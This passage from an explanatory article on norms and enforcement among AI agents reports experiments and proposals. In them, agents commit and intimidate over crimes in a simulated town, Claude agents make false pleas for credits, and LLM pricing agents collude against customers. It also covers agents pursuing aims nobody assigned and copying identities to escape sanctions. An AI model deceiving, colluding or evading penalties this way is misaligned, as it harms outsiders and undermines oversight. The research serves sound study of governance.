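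Victims rarely reported crimes because reporting required walking to the police station. The third study let them report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. The record proved 92 percent of reports, while only 42 percent succeeded without it. Crimes fell from 154 to 118 with the record, and in four of five pairs of runs, the run with the record had fewer crimes. The prompt also told agents that "a reported crime is always proven", so that statement may have had as much effect as the proof itself.

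Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study. An agent that received a sanction typically committed its next crime on its next turn, one simulated hour later. Offenders also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them.

The size of the penalty could explain part of this. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Victims reported a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if the record proved every report. An agent that cared only about points would also have continued unless victims reported more than 38 percent of crimes. But Anchor's reasoning treated a report as more conflict, not as a penalty, so a larger penalty might not have changed its behaviour.

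### When the enforcer cheats

In these three studies, an ordinary central server could also have refused crimes and kept a reliable log. The fourth study tested whether a shared record is useful when nobody can trust the server. It divided the ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the town, checked every action and judged every report. In others, each organisation ran its own check, and an agent's action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. An organisation also could not help judge reports against its own agents.

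In half the runs, one organisation cheated. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log and filed false reports against the others. The totals over five runs were:

| Who checks | Crimes | False reports that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | none filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, all honest | 0 | none filed |
| Every organisation, one cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

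The cheating host rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed against its members. Each of its 55 false reports led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

These figures mostly confirm that the software worked as designed, because the researchers wrote the cheating into the host's code and expected this result. They did not test two organisations that coordinate their lies, or one that refuses the others' legitimate actions.

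The researchers had expected honest agents to fight back or stop reporting crimes when reports achieved nothing. Instead, their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, and no agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation. The statement that the record proves reported crimes stayed in their prompt throughout, and they may have trusted it more than their own experience. The host could therefore keep cheating without losing the agents' cooperation.

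All four studies used one model family, and a single agent instructed to cause conflict committed most of the crimes. Deterrence might work better against agents with less extreme instructions. The researchers also had a stake in their protocol's success, and the agents had no means of attacking it.

Prevention only works for actions that a program can recognise. In the original Emergence World, the population running Claude committed no crimes in the representative run, but it had the most confirmed deception of any population. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none left, when the town's accounts showed that it still had some. A program can prevent theft by blocking the tool for it, but to block a false plea for help it would have to read and judge what agents say to each other.

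### What a sanction needs from its target

If a group can't block an action in advance, it has to rely on punishing it afterwards. Punishment deters only if the offender is still the same agent when the penalty arrives, remembers or anticipates the penalty, and has something to lose. People usually meet all three conditions, but software that can be copied or replaced may not.

- **Lasting identity.** If an owner runs ten copies of an agent and the group excludes one, the other nine can carry on, and the owner can replace the tenth.
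- **Memory.** An owner can restore a version saved before the sanction, which has no record of it. Even without copying, an agent may lose the memory. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could see only the last five rounds.
- **Something to lose.** An agent without money or a valuable reputation loses little when a group fines or shuns it. An owner can keep each copy's stake small by spreading its business over many of them.

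When agents are easy to copy, false accusations also become easier to make. Under Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rules, a newcomer's report is enough to trigger a check, so an owner with a hundred new identities could overwhelm the checker. A platform could start newcomers at a lower reputation, but it would then also ignore reports from honest newcomers.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation can keep an agent honest even though it can restart under a new identity. In the model, a good reputation brings more business, which makes it worth keeping but also gives the agent more to steal. For example, suppose an agent earns a fee of 10 per week from its clients and could at any time steal 50 instead. If it values each week's fee at 0.9 times the previous week's, staying honest is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If theft ended the agent's career, it would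 gain only 50 by stealing, so it would stay honest.

Suppose the agent can buy a new identity for 5. If it then needs five weeks without income to win back its old business, stealing once is worth 50 − 5 + 0.9⁶ × 100, or about 98, which is slightly less than honesty is worth. If it needs only three weeks, stealing is worth about 111, and the agent steals. Whether reputation deters theft therefore depends on both the price of a new identity and how long a newcomer has to wait to be trusted.

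A deposit can make up the difference. If the agent must deposit 20 and loses it when it steals, stealing with a three-week wait is worth about 91, so honesty is better again. Gatta and colleagues point out that a deposit also ties up an honest agent's money, so a larger one makes honest work less profitable.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents something to lose through a new kind of company, the "A-corp". People would own it, but AI agents would run it, and it could hold property and be sued. An agent could act for the company only with the company's digital certificate. A court could then take the company's money or computing power without working out which of its agents caused the harm. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others could waste the company's resources or get it sued.

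The proposal assumes that agents pursue goals that require resources, and that they respond to the threat of losing those resources. Anchor's behaviour is a reason to doubt that all agents would respond. The sanctions in CoordX World left Anchor free to continue, but taking away an agent's computing power stops it even if the threat did not deter it, as removal did in Ye and Steinhardt's environments.

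### Identifying agents

All of these measures require a way to tell agents apart. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals that a sanction could influence. A register of owners would provide only thin identity. It would let a court fine the owner, but owners can be bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and they often can't foresee what their agents will do.

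In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare an identifier for an AI system to an aircraft's tail number, which links the plane to its maintenance and accident history. An AI's identifier could link to its past incidents, its safety certificates and any other agents it has created. Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to an instance, which is roughly one user's conversation with a system. A reputation attached to a single conversation would be little use once the conversation ended, so they suggest that records could also cover a user or a whole system.

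The name or fingerprint of the underlying model isn't enough to identify an individual agent. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains, a fingerprint can group agents that run the same release but can't tell them apart. A platform that banned every agent with a certain fingerprint would punish thousands of unrelated users. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copy its own identifier and verifiably link every helper to the agent that created it. An investigator could then trace a helper's actions to its creator even after the helper had shut down.

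Such links could also make it harder to escape a bad reputation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could inherit a reputation from their creators, and that a sanctioned agent's offspring might start on probation. Creators would then have a reason to be careful about which agents they release. But a well-behaved agent could suffer for something a related agent did.

Some identifiers are already in use. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents that trade over the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an entry in a public register where clients can leave feedback. But Gatta and colleagues note that the standard doesn't tie entries to real people or companies, and that new entries are easy to create. A client who sees an agent's good record therefore can't tell whether its owner has abandoned other entries with bad records.

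Identifiers also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues list other attacks, such as forging an identifier or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. They recommend trying identifiers first where agents can do the most damage, such as in financial transactions. They also recommend letting agents without identifiers use services, perhaps at a slower rate. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to tell whether identifier systems would work at scale.

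## Stable norms that harm people outside the group

Enforcement that withstands false reports and dishonest hosts can protect a harmful norm as well as a useful one. A norm's stability depends on the expectations and payoffs of the agents that follow it, but whether it is good depends on everyone it affects, including people outside the group. Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour (section 5), so a norm can be stable without being good for anyone. More often, a norm benefits the group's members but harms others. For example, a coalition of the coding agents in section 8 gets its members onto the shared machine sooner by making the other agents wait.

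Economists know this problem best as collusion. Two competing shops face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high counts as cooperating and undercutting counts as defecting. Each keeps its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut with cuts of its own. This shared expectation helps both shops but makes their customers pay more. The shops can sustain it without communicating, so competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements, may not apply to them.

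### Pricing algorithms that answer a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave an early demonstration with pairs of simple programs that sold competing products. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the two prices from the previous period, and learned by trial and error which prices were profitable in the long run. Each unit cost 1 to produce. In a single round, competing firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.

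The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. By then, their profits in the main experiment were 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Programs that gave no weight to the future, or could not remember past prices, stayed close to the competitive level.

The researchers count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, they forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both continue as they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable for the first program in more than 95 percent of cases.

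Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 such pairs and saw the same response to a forced cut. But a forced price increase set off a similar response. In 914 of the pairs, every possible combination of previous prices eventually led back to the same pattern, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as in the earlier study. But the best possible plan against the other program's fixed strategy would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before finding it.

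However, after a small forced cut, Calvano and colleagues' programs both cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs for longer, following the original procedure more closely, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. The programs' responses therefore make the simplest form of undercutting unprofitable, but they probably don't deter every form. The high prices, like the late evenings in section 2's office, last partly because nobody tries the alternative.

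Both teams found that the convention is specific to the pair of programs that learned it together. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, profits fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the way to the monopoly level. The programs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Language models make it harder to tell from prices alone whether anyone is enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained one version of a small model against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When paired with a copy of itself, each version charged about twice its cost and earned the same profits. The researchers then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10 percent. Copies of the first version ignored the cut, so it was profitable, while copies of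 the second matched it, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Among the models that the researchers had prompted but not trained for pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

Collusion between language models may also be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36 percent with three, but only 3 percent with five. Language models paired with the older kind of learning program did not sustain collusion.

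### A written ban and a system of penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested what would stop firms run by language models from colluding. Each round, two firms decide how much to produce of each of two products, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms collude by dividing the market so that each makes only one product and has a monopoly on it.

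Suppose a product's price is 100 minus the total quantity, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete in both products, both prices are about 63 and each firm earns about 722 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, the prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 900. A firm that secretly enters the other's market gains an extra 100 once, but loses about 178 in every later round if the division then ends for good. In the notation of section 3, the division can last if d is at least 0.36, so it requires less patience than cooperation did in the prisoner's dilemma.

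The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for themselves. The experiment compared three conditions:

- **No governance.** The agents received no rules about competition.
- **A written prohibition.** Each agent's prompt banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring its decisions. Nothing happened to firms that disobeyed.
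- **Public penalties.** A program monitored the market and penalised firms under a published set of rules. Every round, it told each firm its own status, the other firm's status and how to return to good standing.

The program looked for high market concentration and for firms that changed output in step, kept their quantities too similar for too long, or specialised in one product. A first violation brought a warning. Later penalties were fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and, as a last resort, temporary suspension from the market. Two rounds of good behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

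In the example above, a 35 percent fine takes 315 of the 900 that a firm earns from the division. Competing would be more profitable if the program caught and fined the firm in more than about 56 percent of rounds. With the 75 percent fine, about 26 percent of rounds would be enough.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, with three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) playing against copies of themselves and against each other. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing concentration and specialisation with the competitive equilibrium:

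| | No governance | Written prohibition | Public penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition reduced it from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

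The penalties worked mostly by being imposed, rather than as a threat. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. These agents seem to have learned about the penalties largely by incurring them, unlike the agents in section 3's models, which foresee a penalty and so never incur it.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the program penalised concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to grade collusion. The notices also told firms to diversify, so a firm could have improved its grade by making some of each product while still keeping total output low. Profits fell, but fines could account for part of the drop, and the results do not include the prices customers paid.

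The two governed conditions also differed in more than enforcement. Firms under the penalty system received new information every round and specific advice on how to comply, while the prohibition never changed. To isolate the effect of enforcement, the researchers would have to send the same notices without the fines.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) separated the effect of warnings from that of penalties more cleanly, using a pricing game between two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability averaged 0.57. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market lowered the average to 0.24. When a program instead deducted a penalty for persistently high prices, the average was 0.08. The agents did not know about the penalty and saw only that high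 prices earned them less. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs.

The two experiments suggest that a stated rule can influence some models but is unreliable when obeying it reduces the profit an agent has been told to maximise. An enforced rule works better because it changes that profit. In Garra's experiment, the agents didn't need to know the rule, but they needed many rounds of play to learn what high prices would cost them.

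### Who should make the rules

The firms' agents would have had little reason to vote for these penalties, since dividing the market made both firms richer. Customers would have wanted the penalties, but they were not members of the group. The kind of self-government described in section 8 therefore can't be relied on to protect outsiders, however fair its procedures are to members.

A group can also acquire new aims of its own. In July 2026, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents described in section 8 had conventions and a division of labour that came to serve aims nobody had assigned to them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with this episode.

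Törnberg distinguishes what a group of agents can accomplish from whether it serves purposes people have set, and argues that an institution can improve one while damaging the other. Törnberg proposes dividing authority by level, so that humans decide what the group is for and which risks are acceptable, while agents decide how to do the work without asking permission at every step. The proposal builds on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules for everyday conduct, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who may make those decisions.

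Törnberg's main example is science done by AI agents. A public funder could set a goal, such as finding a treatment for a disease, and reward results that others have independently confirmed. The agents would choose the hypotheses and methods. The funder must not control the findings, or the agents would have an incentive to report whatever it hoped to hear.

Human direction is one of seven principles in Törnberg's proposal. The others are that:

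- agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it;
- those in authority should have to explain their decisions, and others should be able to appeal;
- different bodies should handle tasks that require different standards, such as judging whether a result is sound and whether it is important;
- agents should form judgments independently before they compare them;
- the institution should reward criticism and correct its errors;
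- its designers should test the rules and revise them.

Applying these principles one at a time can harm people outside the group. For instance, a journal could require agents to review papers before submitting their own. This would satisfy the principle of contribution, but the agents could then agree to approve each other's work. That norm might be very stable, because each agent depends on the others' approval, and readers would receive unreliable science. Törnberg suggests having others review the reviews. MoltJournal, an experimental journal that Törnberg designed and runs, applies several of the principles, but the article reports no results from it.

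Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a related case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They argue that safety researchers should test models together with the institution they will work in, because well-behaved models can still produce harmful results as a group. The tests would vary who belongs to the group, how it enforces rules and how members can regain good standing after a violation. They also warn against simply maximising cooperation. Colluding firms, for example, would score highly on a test that measured only how well agents cooperate.

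Their poster adds that humans should have a say in the values of agent institutions as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems could design and run those institutions themselves. This is a stronger argument than one based on human competence, because it would still apply if AI systems became better than any legislature at writing rules.

### Objections to rules from above

Rules that humans impose may never become shared expectations. Törnberg acknowledges that an organisation's formal rules can differ widely from what its members do. The firms under public penalties reduced their collusion, but nothing in the results indicates that they came to expect fair competition from each other. They may have responded only to the fines. If so, they would divide the market again whenever the program stopped working or they found a form of collusion it could not detect. Researchers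 could test this by switching the penalties off halfway through, telling the agents, and checking whether they go back to dividing the market.

Imposed rules can be useful without becoming shared expectations. The automatic catch limits in section 8 are an example. But such rules depend on continuous monitoring and on whoever controls the monitoring.

That authority may serve its own interests or those of the firms it regulates. In the market experiment, whoever sets the threshold for concentration decides which firms pay fines. An established firm could lobby for a threshold that penalises a cheaper competitor as soon as it grows. Even an honest authority faces difficult judgments, because specialisation is not always harmful. In the numerical example, specialisation leaves each product to the firm that can make it for less, and customers lose only because the firms also restrict output.

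Törnberg answers that human authority must itself be accountable to the people it affects, with public records and independent appeals. This is sensible, but it leaves open who will hold the authority to account, a problem section 2 raised about rulers in general. Like Genoa's *podestà*, a regulator of AI agents would need its own reason to stay neutral.

Better models might also make much of this machinery unnecessary. In Garra's experiment, the warning alone removed more than half of the excess price, and newer models might respond more strongly. A model that refuses to collude would also refuse in markets that no regulator monitors. The Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods*, a 2026 essay, favours institutional design but accepts that aligned models are still needed. It draws a comparison with a company, which does not rely solely on its employees being good people.

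But good intentions help less when an agent doesn't recognise the harm. The self-contained pricing rules that Tran and Yu found in many models do not refer to the rival. A model might refuse to carry out a plan to collude, but with such a rule it could keep prices high without any plan. A firm that earns more with a colluding model also has a reason to keep using it. A memo that the Cooperative AI Foundation produced after a workshop with the Brookings Institution therefore recommends testing how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, and continuing to monitor them after release.
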